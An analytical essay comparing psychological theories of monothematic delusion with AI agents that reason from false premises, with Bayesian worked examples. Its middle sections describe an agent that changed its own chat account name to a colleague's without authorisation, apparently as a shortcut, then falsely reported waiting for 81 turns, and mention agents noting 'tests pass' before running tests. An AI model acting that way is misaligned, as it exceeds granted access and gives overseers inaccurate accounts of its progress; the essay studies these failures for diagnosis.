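# AI agents that reason soundly from a false picture of the world: what theories of delusion suggest

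## Delusions about one subject, and agents that act on a false premise

A monothematic delusion is a single delusional belief, or a few on one theme, in a person whose other thinking may be normal. Psychologists have studied such delusions closely since about 1990 and have proposed rival explanations. Some AI agents fail in a way that looks similar. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results. Such an agent can plan competently and still fail because its plan rests on a false belief about its situation. This similarity raises the practical question of whether psychologists' explanations of human delusions can help people find and correct an agent's errors.

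### Capgras delusion

Capgras delusion has shaped the field more than any other case. A man with this delusion agrees that the woman in front of him looks exactly like his wife, but insists that she is a stranger or an impostor. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay stress in *Delusional Belief* that little else need be wrong with him. He still recognises faces, including his wife's, and may reason as well as anyone on other subjects. Skin-conductance experiments indicate that he lacks the bodily response that a familiar face normally sets off.

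Other monothematic delusions are just as narrow. Some patients take their own reflection for a stranger. Others, with a paralysed left arm, say that the arm belongs to someone else, perhaps the examiner. Polythematic delusions, by contrast, range over unrelated topics. The mathematician John Nash, who had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, expected to become Emperor of Antarctica and also believed that his real name was Johann von Nassau. Many researchers start with the narrow cases because it seems easier to find out what went wrong when only one belief is affected.

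The glossary of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes a delusion as a false belief based on an incorrect inference about external reality. The person keeps the belief despite obvious proof against it and despite what nearly everyone else thinks.

Defining a delusion as a false belief is a problem because delusions can be true. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers observed that a delusion of jealousy remains a delusion even if the spouse really is unfaithful, since the patient is right only by luck and holds the belief in the same unhealthy way. People can also mistake a true belief for a delusion. When Martha Mitchell, the wife of President Nixon's attorney general, voiced concerns about corruption in the White House, others at first dismissed her as delusional, but she was right. Some delusions can't be checked at all, such as a patient's claim that an invisible agent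 controls her every move. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that a belief that arose and persisted exactly as delusions do, but happened to be true, should arguably still count as one. And some false beliefs aren't delusions, such as a mistaken departure time that someone gets from misreading a bus timetable.

Clinicians therefore consider how a person holds a belief as well as what the belief is. The usual signs of delusion are implausibility, resistance to evidence and unwarranted certainty. Implausibility is obvious when a patient says that she is dead. An everyday belief can be implausible in context, because the person has nothing to support it. One of Coltheart's co-authors, Robyn Langdon, saw a patient who was sure that her neighbour meant her harm. When asked about the last time she had known this, the patient described how provocatively the neighbour had jingled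 her keys. Resistance to evidence means that neither argument nor counter-evidence shifts the belief. Unwarranted certainty means that the patient feels the belief is beyond question and needs no proof.

All of these signs have exceptions. A patient's conviction can waver, and patients do not always act on what they say. Coltheart and colleagues note that patients with Capgras delusion do not go looking for the real spouse. Some philosophers have concluded that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. Coltheart and colleagues think this goes too far, since a patient may have good reasons not to act, such as fear of hospital. The dispute bears on the comparison with software because we infer an agent's beliefs mainly from what it does.

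### What an agent believes

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a web page or the output of a command, revises its estimate of the situation, chooses an action, and then observes the result. It never sees the whole situation, so it has to plan from the estimate. The formal name for that estimate is the belief state, which Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, write as

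bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ).

Here sₜ is the true state of the environment at step t, hₜ is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and bₜ(s) is the probability, given that history, that the true state is s. Suppose an agent has sent a message and seen no error. Its belief state might put 0.95 on "the right person has the message" and 0.05 on the opposite. It will then plan as though the message had arrived. A belief that the agent plans from is a premise.

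The belief state is an estimate of how things stand now. The agent's world model also covers how the environment changes, for instance that colleagues answer messages and that a closed door needs opening.

Few language-model agents compute a probability for each possible state. Their estimate usually stays implicit in a growing transcript that mixes outdated facts with current ones and guesses with observations. Luo and colleagues built a system that makes the agent write the estimate down so that a second component can check it for two kinds of fault. A belief state is internally inconsistent if its parts conflict, as when it lists a microwave as both open and closed. It is externally inconsistent if it conflicts with the latest observation or with other evidence from the run. The distinction also applies to patients with delusions, though Luo and colleagues do not make that comparison.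 The belief "This woman looks like my wife and is an impostor" contains no contradiction but conflicts with the evidence, so a check for internal consistency alone would miss the error.

An agent's "beliefs" in this sense are what its text and actions presuppose. The term implies nothing about experience, and the analogy with patients is weak here because a patient with Capgras delusion feels that something is missing when he looks at his wife.

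### The agent that waited for Alex

A run in *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows what acting on a false premise can look like. The paper presents a simulated software company built to test agents on office work. The company has internal websites for code, documents and project management, and a chat service the agent can use to message colleagues. Other language models play the colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities.

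In this run, an agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes through the released log step by step. The agent had logged into the chat as an administrator. It opened the user management page with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two people with that name. The agent then guessed addresses for the repository and the company wiki and ran two web searches, all without success. Next, it opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote: "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL".

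After that it did nothing but wait. Each time the system prompted it to continue, it answered that it was waiting for Alex Turner to reply. It gave this answer 81 times, until the run ended after 22 minutes. It had copied nothing, started no server and never restored the account name. (Xu and colleagues describe the episode as the renaming of another user. The log, according to Wang and colleagues, shows that the agent renamed itself.)

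The agent's false premise is that Alex Turner has received its question. If that were true, waiting would make sense. Someone who has asked a colleague for an address and can't continue without it waits for the answer, and tells anyone who asks that she is waiting. The greeting fits a related belief, that the conversation on the screen was with Alex.

The false premise does not explain the agent's earlier steps. The agent renamed its account before it had written to anybody, so a belief about a message cannot have led it to do that. Wang and colleagues trace the whole episode to that decision to alter the directory when the agent could have searched it, and add that the task gave the agent no authority to change user records. The failed guesses and searches did not follow from the premise either, since they were attempts to find the repository without Alex.

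The false premise explains why the agent waited, but not why it was still waiting at the eighty-first turn. Even a person quite sure that Alex had the question would, after a while, send a reminder or try somebody else. If colleagues usually answer, each turn without a reply also makes it a little less likely that the message reached the right one. Waiting that long therefore requires a further fault, either in how the agent revised its beliefs or in how it planned. Luo and colleagues call this pattern "belief trapping", meaning that an agent keeps acting without getting any closer to its goal.

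The screen showed better evidence than silence. The directory listed two Alex Turners, and the conversation header showed Mike Chen's name. Wang and colleagues found no step at which the agent checked either.

The run resembles Capgras delusion only in part, and the parallel is an inference. Wang and colleagues analyse the run in the vocabulary of fault-tolerant computing, and Xu and colleagues list it under "Deceiving oneself". In both the run and the delusion, one belief is wrong, contrary evidence is in plain view, and much of the later conduct would be reasonable if the belief were true. But "Alex has my message" is an ordinary thing to think, and it is implausible only in its context, like the belief about the neighbour with the keys. Capgras patients keep their belief despite the protests of spouses, friends and clinicians, but nobody told the agent that it had written to the wrong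 person, so the run doesn't show how it would have responded to correction. The log contains the agent's flat assertions but no measure of its confidence. The run therefore displays at most a weak form of each of the three signs. It is also old. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested finished about 30% of the tasks, and the episode doesn't show how often current models make this kind of mistake.

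### Valid actions, wrong picture

An observer who judged the agent's replies one at a time would have found little to object to. Two measures from Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, show what such an observer misses. Local validity, L, concerns the single action. It is 1 if the action is valid at the step where the agent takes it and 0 if it is not. World-state fidelity, F, concerns the picture behind the action. To find it, the investigator splits the state of the task into components, gives each a weight w so that the weights add up to 1, and measures the distance d between what the agent's record implies about that component and what is actually so. The error is

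e = √(w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + …),

and fidelity is F = 1 − e. The gap between the two measures is L − F.

In a made-up calculation for the waiting agent, four components each have a weight of 0.25, and the distance on each is 0 if the agent is right about it and 1 if it is wrong.

- Alex has the question. The agent takes this to be so, and it is not: d = 1.
- A reply from Alex is on its way. Wrong again: d = 1.
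- Waiting will move the task forward. Also wrong: d = 1.
- The repository still needs copying. Correct: d = 0.

The error is √0.75, or about 0.87, and fidelity is about 0.13. The agent's action, a truthful-sounding report that it is waiting, breaks no rule of the chat or the task, so L = 1. The gap is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. Whenever an action is valid, the gap equals the error e, since 1 − (1 − e) = e. A large gap therefore marks an agent that behaves properly, step by step, in a situation that does not exist. Song and Cai have measured the gap on several benchmarks. In earlier experiments, reported in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026), they found that agents usually lose track of the true state before they take their first invalid action.

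A measure that averages over the whole state will tend to understate the monothematic case, in which only one belief is wrong. The three errors in the example are one error and two consequences of it. An investigator who had listed only the first, beside three correct components, would have got an error of √0.25, or 0.5. With twenty equally weighted components and one mistake, the error drops to √0.05, about 0.22, and fidelity is 0.78, even though the whole plan may rest on the mistaken component. Song and Cai require the investigator to fix components and weights before looking at the outcomes. This prevents the investigator from choosing them to suit the results, but it does not give a crucial premise more weight than one the plan doesn't depend on.

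Whether the renaming was a valid action also depends on what "valid" means. It was valid in the narrow sense that the chat software accepted the change of name, but not if a valid action must also be one that the task authorised.

### False statements, lies and wrong goals

Several other failures can look like this one from outside. The most familiar is the isolated false statement, where a model gets a fact wrong and nothing further depends on it. The word "delusion" already has a different use in AI research, for some of these errors. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to wrong answers that a model gives with more confidence than it shows on average when it is right. When one mid-sized model was tested on a set of general-knowledge questions, between 21% and 78% of its errors met this definition, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.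 These answers share something with clinical delusions, since the models tended to reaffirm them when asked to reconsider. But no plan depends on a wrong answer to a quiz question, so correcting it need not change anything else the model does, whereas correcting the belief that Alex has the question would remove the reason for waiting.

A liar has an accurate picture but reports a false one, so his statements are false while his plans follow the truth. If the agent had known that Alex never got the message, and had wanted the address, it would probably have written to the real Alex at some point. It never did, which is some evidence of a sincere mistake. This is not strong evidence, because an agent that had given up and was only pretending to continue would have left much the same log. The renaming is more suspicious, because the agent typed the new name itself, and Xu and colleagues read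 it as a fake shortcut past the hard part of the task.

An agent with a wrong goal would do the wrong thing even if it understood its situation perfectly. If this agent had only wanted to look busy, telling it about Mike Chen would have changed nothing, but if it wanted the repository, it should have gone to Alex once it was told. One log isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody interrupted the run to give the agent the news. Experiments that change the premise, the planning or the goal one at a time can distinguish between them.

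### Three accounts of delusion

To explain a monothematic delusion, Coltheart and colleagues ask both what first brought the idea to mind and why the person accepted it despite so much evidence against it. Rival theories disagree about how much has to go wrong for both to happen.

According to the one-factor account, the only abnormality needed for a delusion is a strange experience, which the person explains through more or less normal reasoning. In the two-factor account, an abnormal experience also suggests the idea, but there is a second fault, usually in belief evaluation, the process that should test the idea against everything else the person knows and reject it. The prediction-error account doesn't sharply separate perceiving from believing. It attributes delusions to faulty signals of the difference between what the brain expected and what it observed, which give some evidence too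 much weight and some too little.

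## The one-factor account: normal reasoning from an abnormal input

### Maher's theory

The psychologist Brendan Maher proposed in a 1974 paper that a delusion is an ordinary attempt to explain an extraordinary experience. In the paper's French edition, *Pensée délirante et désordre perceptif* (Maher, 2020), he rejects the rival idea that deluded patients reason badly, because nobody had shown that they reason differently from other people. On his account, the puzzling experience comes from a disorder that may start in the senses, in the control of attention or elsewhere in the nervous system.

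Nie (2023), in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion*, criticises the theory but first describes the kind of experience Maher had in mind. Shapes, colours and sounds stay normal, but the patient consciously feels that something is different and that it matters, without knowing what it is. Everyone has this feeling occasionally. When Maher shaved off his beard, one colleague correctly noticed a change but put it down to a new kind of tie. In Capgras delusion, the feeling itself is faulty because nothing about the patient's wife has changed, but on Maher's view the husband looks for an explanation just as the colleague did.

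Maher also drew on a 1963 experiment in which Torsten Nielsen gave 28 people false visual feedback about their own hand movements. Only two guessed that they were looking at an artificial hand. The explanations Maher quoted from the others included magnetism, hypnosis and control by an outside force. If one odd experience in a laboratory can lead ordinary people to explanations like these, a man who has such an experience every time he sees his wife might well reach a strange conclusion. The experiment supports Maher's account of how a delusion starts, but it doesn't show why anyone would go on believing it, since the participants were only guessing at what had happened to them.

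To explain why patients keep their delusions, Maher compared them with scientists, who often keep a favourite theory after their colleagues have dropped it. A patient may have been very frightened before he found his explanation and relieved afterwards. The experience also keeps coming back, so from his point of view the evidence keeps growing. To give up the belief, he would have to trust other people's senses over his own.

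### Why the experience need not be enough

Some people seem to have the abnormal experience without becoming deluded, and critics have long treated this as a refutation of Maher's theory. The philosophers Ema Sullivan-Bissett and Paul Noordhof, who defend a modern version of it, answer that the theory never implied that everyone with the experience would become deluded. Their 2024 paper, *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion, Again*, defines a factor as a departure from normality. Many other things help to cause a delusion, including the patient's memories, motives and habits of thought, but they count as factors only if they are abnormal. The two sides disagree only about whether any of these other causes is abnormal.

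Healthy people differ in how suspicious they are, how readily they accept supernatural explanations, and how much they trust their own experience over what others tell them. Two people with the same experience could therefore form different beliefs even if both reason normally.

Other defenders deny that the experiences are the same. Maher thought that deluded patients' experiences are more intense and last longer. Sakakibara's *Intensity of Experience* (2018) develops this idea, arguing that an intense experience can overwhelm a person's judgement as strong fear can. Nie replies that someone in a hurry to explain a feeling would be more likely to settle on a plausible explanation than a far-fetched one.

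### People who believe that aliens abducted them

Sullivan-Bissett's main evidence for normal variation comes from people outside the clinic who believe that aliens have abducted them. Estimates of their number run from several thousand worldwide to 3.7 million in America alone. *Unimpaired Abduction to Alien Abduction* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2020) traces many of these beliefs to sleep paralysis. The body can't move during dreaming sleep, and people sometimes wake before the paralysis has worn off. About 30% of people have experienced this at least once, and about three-quarters of those also hallucinated. They may see figures by the bed, hear buzzing, or feel electricity in their bodies or a sense of floating. Most people haven't heard of sleep paralysis, so the experience puzzles them.

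Some people dismiss the episode, while others read about such experiences, find a therapist who favours the abduction explanation, and come up with further details under hypnosis. All eleven abductees in a study by Susan Clancy and colleagues had begun to suspect an abduction after an episode of this kind.

Researchers have found little sign of mental illness among people who believe aliens abducted them. In one study they scored higher than a comparison group on questionnaires about magical thinking, dissociation and absorption in imaginative experiences, and many held New Age beliefs. But plenty of people with these traits have no such belief. The belief is bizarre and stubborn, yet it seems to need only a strange experience and some common habits of thought. Sullivan-Bissett argues that the same explanation should be enough for Capgras delusion unless someone can point to a relevant difference.

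People who believe aliens abducted them are a difficult case for two-factor theorists. Max Coltheart, who links the second factor to damage in the right frontal lobe, accepts that these people show no sign of such damage and suggests that New Age thinking plays the same role in them. Sullivan-Bissett objects that this lets the second factor be either a deficit or a style of thinking, depending on what the case requires.

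Brain damage is the obvious candidate for a relevant difference, since many patients with monothematic delusions have it. Sullivan-Bissett replies that brain damage doesn't by itself put a person's reasoning outside the normal range. That is true, but the particular damage these patients have might. A social difference also weakens the comparison. Abductees can find books and therapists that encourage the belief, and hypnosis gives them new "memories" to support it, while the Capgras patient's friends and doctors all tell him he is wrong. Ordinary reasoning might be enough to sustain a belief with that much encouragement but not without it.

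### Nie's objections

Nie doubts that normal reasoning would lead someone to believe in an impostor. A husband who feels nothing when he sees his wife could conclude that he no longer loves her or that something has happened to his brain. Both ideas would explain his lack of feeling and fit the fact that she looks like his wife and knows things only his wife would know.

Patients also seem to have the knowledge they would need to reject the delusion. Andrew Young and Kate Leafhead tested a man who believed he was dead by asking him which of 30 famous people were still alive. He did as well as eight people of similar age and education. When Young asked Capgras patients what they would think if he told them his own wife had been replaced, they often called the idea unbelievable or a sign of madness. Nie concludes that something besides the experience must sustain the belief.

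Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof answer that an implausible belief can still be easy to understand. A woman in an abusive relationship may see that the facts count against her belief that her partner respects her, but keep believing it because of how the relationship feels to her. A Capgras patient may likewise give his own experience more weight than other people's word. They add that the idea of an impostor isn't so exotic, given the rumours that lookalikes have replaced Paul McCartney and Avril Lavigne.

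The two sides also disagree about experiments on reasoning. In a common test, people watch coloured beads being drawn from one of two jars with opposite mixtures and say when they are sure which jar it is. People with delusions tend to decide after fewer beads. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof point out that, by the rules of probability, the other participants are too cautious. People who decide quickly are also not especially likely to stick to their conclusions, whereas deluded patients do stick to theirs, and most of the evidence comes from schizophrenia. Nie (2025), in *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion*, replies that many two-factor theorists stopped proposing hasty conclusions as the second factor more than a decade ago. Their current candidates include poor working memory and a bias against contrary evidence, and researchers have linked both to delusions.

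Much of the argument depends on what counts as normal. Nie argues that if nobody has to say where the normal range of reasoning ends, a sceptic could equally put the strange experience inside the normal range and say that delusions have no factors at all. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof do offer a criterion, by which reasoning is outside the normal range if it is much harder to correct than we would expect in people generally if they had experiences like the patient's.

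The comparison should be with other people who feel nothing when they see their spouses, and such people are hard to find. Nie adds in a 2025 reply that the skin-conductance experiments on Capgras patients give no evidence of the "profound" experience the theory appeals to. The evidence on Capgras delusion seems to favor Nie, although an association between a bias and a delusion doesn't show that the bias caused it. The criterion is much easier to apply to software, because an investigator can give the same false input to many copies of a model, give a true one to many others, and compare how they reason.

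### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

Applied to agents, the one-factor account describes a model that reasons as well as usual from a bad input. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect this of capable models, because it found that they act largely in line with their beliefs, and a model that does so will also act on a false belief. The researchers inferred a single underlying belief from some of a model's answers, such as its probability estimates, and used it to predict other responses they had held back, including decisions. The inferred belief accounted for 60–90% of the variation for highly capable models, while weaker models followed their beliefs less closely.

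A clear example of a bad input is one the model produces itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that a model trained to imitate an expert can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world, which they call self-delusion. They don't connect it with Maher, so the comparison is this report's inference.

Suppose that one of two servers, A or B, has failed, and that each is equally likely to be the one. A technician can see a fault light and works on the failed server 90% of the time. A model learns from a log of the technician's actions, but the log doesn't record the light. When the model sees that the technician has restarted A, Bayes' rule gives

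P(A failed | restart A) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

This is right, because the technician knew which server had failed. Now the model takes over. It can't see the light, so it picks a server at random and restarts A. If it then finds "restart A" in its record and applies the same rule, it gets 0.9 again. But a random choice carries no information about the fault, so the probability should still be 0.5.

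The error compounds. Suppose the technician's next action also has a 90% chance of matching the failed server, whatever the first action was. The model, now 90% confident in A, will choose A again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it does, its confidence rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%, up from 50% at the start, without it having observed anything.

Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(restart A). This means that the model set the action itself, without the knowledge that guided the technician, so the action says nothing about its usual cause:

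P(A failed | do(restart A)) = P(A failed) = 0.5.

The model can still learn from what happens next, for instance from whether the website comes back.

The mistake requires a hidden confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome that the model can't observe. Here the confounder is the fault, which determines both what the technician does and whether a restart helps. If the model could observe the fault light, its own action would add no information about the fault, and both calculations would give the same answer. If the technician had been guessing too, the technician's choice would carry no information about the fault, and the model would have no misleading pattern to learn. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem is small when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

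Another simulation involved a choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert that the model imitated chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run, machine 1 was the best, but a model that treated its own choices as evidence played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, even though it won only five times.

The model kept choosing machine 3 despite losing because each choice raised the odds that this machine was the best, compared with any other, by more than a loss lowered them. Choosing machine 3 multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and losing multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together they double the odds, so each losing play makes the model more confident in machine 3. If its choices were treated as interventions, only the factor of 1/3 would apply. In all three runs done that way, the model ended up mostly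 playing the best machine.

This is close to an ideal example for the one-factor account. The first model follows Bayes' rule throughout and goes wrong only in what it counts as evidence, though anyone watching it would think it couldn't learn from evidence. A two-factor theorist could reply that telling your own actions from evidence is part of belief evaluation, which would mean the model's evaluation is faulty. The example doesn't settle where to draw the line between input and evaluation.

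### Self-delusion in language models

A language model can make the same mistake because it reads its own earlier words along with everyone else's. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the human writing it learned from, people who name an author usually know who it is. The model may therefore take its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and repeat the claim with more confidence.

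The agent that waited for Alex Turner may have done something similar when it greeted Mike Chen with "Hi Alex". People who write "Hi Alex" are nearly always writing to Alex, so the agent could have taken its own greeting as evidence that Alex was there. Each time it later said it was waiting for Alex, it would have added a little more evidence. That might explain how it could keep believing this through 81 turns of silence, but nobody has tested this explanation, and it can't be confirmed from the log.

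Douglas and colleagues argue that training a larger model on more of the same data would not fix the problem, which comes from what the data leave out. They prove that, in a simplified setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the problem, and they report fewer such errors after retraining in simple games. Ortega and colleagues, however, warn that a model retrained on a web full of its own text will only confirm its delusions. The two claims are compatible if the retraining data that Douglas and colleagues have in mind include the results of the model's actions. For example, a model that has copied a successful stock trader without seeing what the trader knew expects every trade to make a profit. Once it trains on its own trades and their results, it learns that many lose money. A web page containing a model's guess about Maxwell doesn't include a result that would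 show whether the guess was right.

Many current assistants have been trained further on their own outputs, which Douglas and colleagues suggest may have reduced the problem. Their experiments used small models in games, so they don't show how often today's agents make this mistake.

Developers can also guard against it in the software around the model. In *EvoBelief* (2026), the model predicts what an action will do, then reports whether the prediction came true and updates its estimate of the situation from what it observed. Separate code decides whether the result counts as evidence for any of the general rules the agent has learned. This keeps the model from treating its own verdict as evidence, although the model could still misread the observation.

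### Old notes, summaries and hearsay

Most false premises probably have more ordinary causes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks, describes agents that lose track of earlier decisions or declare half-finished jobs done. One difficulty is that the record of a long task may not fit into the text a model can read at once. The surrounding software then has to summarise or discard some of the record, which the survey notes puts correctness at risk.

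A summary can turn an accurate record into a false premise. Suppose it shortens "Mike thinks Alex may have the address" to "Alex has the address". A later agent working from the summary can't tell that this was a guess. If it writes to Alex and waits for a reply, it is reasoning sensibly from the information it has.

Stored notes can mislead an agent even if they were true when written. An agent may have noted in March that a program keeps its settings in a certain file. If a colleague moved the settings in May, an agent that relies on the note in June will carefully edit a file the program no longer uses. An agent can also write "tests pass" in its notes before running the tests, and later read this as a record of what happened. That comes close to self-delusion, since the agent is treating its own output as evidence. Agents that inherit notes therefore need some way to check them.

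Users supply false premises too. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space might sincerely say that the photographs are already backed up. If the backup failed overnight, a competent agent could delete the only copies. Still, it would be tiresome if agents refused to believe anything they hadn't checked. How far an agent should rely on such a report depends on what would happen if it were false.

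These inputs are all quite unlike the abnormal datum in Capgras delusion. The patient looks for an explanation because his experience feels wrong. A stale note looks just like a fresh one, so nothing about it prompts the agent to investigate, and the agent relies on it as a traveller might rely on last year's timetable. Maher's account therefore describes what happens after the input quite well in these agents, but it fits the input itself badly.

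### What the account predicts

If the bad input is the only fault, correcting it should be enough. Once the agent learns that the settings have moved, it should edit the right file without any change to the model or its instructions. Other competent agents given the same false note should make the same mistake, and the agent's work on unrelated tasks should be unaffected.

Correcting the source of an error may repair only part of the agent's input. The agent may already have copied the false premise into summaries, messages and plans that remain in its record, and a model prone to self-delusion will treat its own past actions as evidence for the premise. People may also need time to give up a delusion. Maher expected patients to cling to their explanations as scientists do, so a delusion that outlasts the abnormal experience for a while doesn't refute his account.

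Recovery would not prove the one-factor account right either. Drugs that relieve delusions in schizophrenia may work by making the strange experiences less intense, as the one-factor account would predict. But Nie points out that this fits the two-factor account equally well, because on that account a delusion needs two faults and removing either may help. Similarly, if an agent recovers once it has the right information, the false input was necessary for its error, but the agent may have a second fault as well. A better test would be to leave the false input in place, show the agent good evidence against it, and see which it believes.

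## The two-factor account: an idea that should have been rejected

Two-factor theorists think people with delusions would fail that test. Coltheart and colleagues think we need one explanation for what suggested the idea and another for why the patient didn't reject it. The first factor is whatever produced the abnormal datum, the odd signal that prompted the idea. It determines what the delusion is about, so it varies from one delusion to another. The second factor is a failure of belief evaluation, which they expect to find in every patient with a monothematic delusion.

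### What suggested the impostor

Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so a change in conductance shows that the body has responded to something, even if the person hasn't noticed. In 1997 Hadyn Ellis and colleagues measured skin conductance while people looked at famous and unfamiliar faces. Healthy people responded more strongly to the famous faces, and so did psychiatric patients whose delusions had nothing to do with identity. Five patients with Capgras delusion responded no more strongly to famous faces than to unfamiliar ones, although they recognised every famous face. A 2007 study found the same pattern when the familiar faces belonged to patients' own relatives.

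Coltheart and colleagues conclude that the five patients had intact face recognition and an intact autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating and heart rate, but that the link between the two had failed.

When a husband's body doesn't respond to his wife, he can arrive at the idea that she is an impostor through what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abductive inference. Someone notices a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, even an absurd one, and so has some reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The husband's body should not respond to a stranger, so he makes no error in thinking of the idea, only in believing it.

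So far the account is close to Maher's, but Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2010), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, argue that the husband is unaware of any of this process. People can't perceive the activity of their autonomic nervous systems, so he has no strange experience to explain. The first thing he is conscious of is the belief that this woman isn't his wife. If they are right, the two-factor account doesn't need the "profound" experience that nobody has found in Capgras patients. The comparison with software also becomes less strained, because a false input can mislead an agent without feeling like anything.

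### The same signal without the delusion

In 1995 Daniel Tranel and colleagues tested patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the lower part near the midline of the brain. Like the Capgras patients, these patients responded no more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. But they had no delusion, and Tranel later told Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton that the patients identified their spouses and relatives correctly. If a missing response were enough to cause Capgras delusion, they should have had it.

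Coltheart and colleagues turn this argument into a recipe for studying any monothematic delusion:

1. Find an impairment that would give the patient an abnormal datum.
2. Check that the delusion, if it were true, would lead someone to expect that datum.
3. Look for people who have the same impairment but no delusion.
4. Look for damage to the right lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the right frontal lobe, which they think belief evaluation depends on.

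They apply the recipe to several other delusions.

| Delusion | What may suggest it | Who has the same problem without the delusion |
|---|---|---|
| "My wife is an impostor" (Capgras) | Familiar faces set off no bodily response | Patients with ventromedial frontal damage |
| "People I know are following me in disguise" (Fregoli) | Strangers' faces set off a strong bodily response | A patient who found strangers' faces highly familiar |
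| "I am dead" (Cotard) | Nothing sets off a bodily response | People with pure autonomic failure |
| "The person in the mirror is a stranger" | Poor face perception, or not understanding mirrors | Other people with either problem |
| "Someone else moves my body" | Feedback from a movement doesn't match what the patient expected | A patient who gets no feedback from movement |
| "This arm belongs to someone else" | The patient can't move the left arm | Many people with left-sided paralysis |

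TH, a man with the mirror delusion, treated mirrors as windows. When an examiner held an object over TH's shoulder, where he could see it only in the mirror, he reached into or around the mirror to get it. To him, a face in the mirror belonged to somebody in another room, so it couldn't be his own.

Nobody had measured bodily responses in Fregoli or Cotard delusion, so their proposed causes are guesses, although a simple skin-conductance test could refute them. The evidence is much stronger for the delusion that one's paralysed arm belongs to someone else, because many people have the same paralysis and still know the arm is theirs.

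### How much evidence it takes

A calculation shows what belief evaluation ought to do. Bayes' rule can take this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a husband starts out 1000 to 1 sure that the woman in his kitchen is his wife. His body then fails to respond to her, which is 5000 times likelier if she is an impostor. The odds of an impostor become

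(1/1000) × 5000 = 5,

or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 5/6, about 83%. Now his friends vouch for her, and she remembers things only his wife would know. If this testimony is 100 times likelier when she really is his wife, the odds of an impostor fall to

5 × (1/100) = 1/20.

The probability that she is his wife is then 20/21, or about 95%. A man who reasons like this may be unsettled for a while, but he will still believe that she is his wife.

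If he ignores the testimony, the probability of an impostor stays at 83% and he remains deluded. He will also remain deluded if he treats it as favouring the hypothesis that the woman is his wife by only 3 to 1, because the probability of an impostor is then still about 63%.

He can also stay deluded by accepting the testimony in full and then counting the missing response again. If his body fails to respond the next time he meets his wife, and he treats this as new evidence of the same strength, the odds of an impostor rise from 1/20 to 250, a probability of 99.6%. This is a mistake because the two missing responses aren't independent. Whether she is a stranger or his brain has changed, a man whose body didn't respond yesterday should expect it not to respond today, so the second likelihood ratio is close to 1. If he makes this mistake every day, the odds of an impostor rise 50-fold each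 day, even if he also hears the testimony again daily and gives it full weight.

An agent could make either mistake. If its notes contain a false statement, it may read that statement again at every step, as the husband meets his wife every day. Measuring the agent's confidence repeatedly could help tell the two mistakes apart. An agent that ignores contrary evidence should stay about as confident as it was, while one that counts the same note as new evidence each time it reads it should become more confident.

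### Two views of the second factor

Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton think the second factor is a failure to take in new evidence. In their example, the husband starts with a probability of 1 in 100 that the woman is a stranger. The missing response is 999 times more likely if she is, which raises the probability to about 91%. They suggest that the ventromedial patients also believe at first that they are seeing a stranger, but drop the idea once they hear the testimony. Capgras patients disregard the testimony or explain it away, often by inventing small differences between the wife and the "stranger".

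It can be reasonable to doubt a report that conflicts with a well-supported belief. In another of their examples, a man who is 99% sure that a woman is a stranger and not his wife should think it less than 2% likely that he will get a report that is good evidence she is his wife. But if he does get one, he has to take it into account. On their figures, it should lower the probability that she is a stranger from 99% to about 52%, and a second, independent report should lower it to about 1%.

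They know of no evidence that ventromedial patients ever have the delusion, even briefly. Researchers could find out by asking patients to identify their spouses straight after the injury.

Two years later McKay, in *Delusional Inference*, accepted that delusions have two factors but disputed this description of the second. McKay first objected that the starting probability is far too high. A man who sees his wife once a day, and each time thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that she is a stranger, expects to find her replaced more than three times a year. If he expects it once in ten years, which is still unusual, his starting probability is 0.00027, and the same missing response raises the probability that she is a stranger to only 21%.

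McKay also asks why testimony would cure the ventromedial patients. If the absence of the response was striking enough to outweigh the wife's own word, it should also outweigh the word of friends, especially since the response is still missing when they speak.

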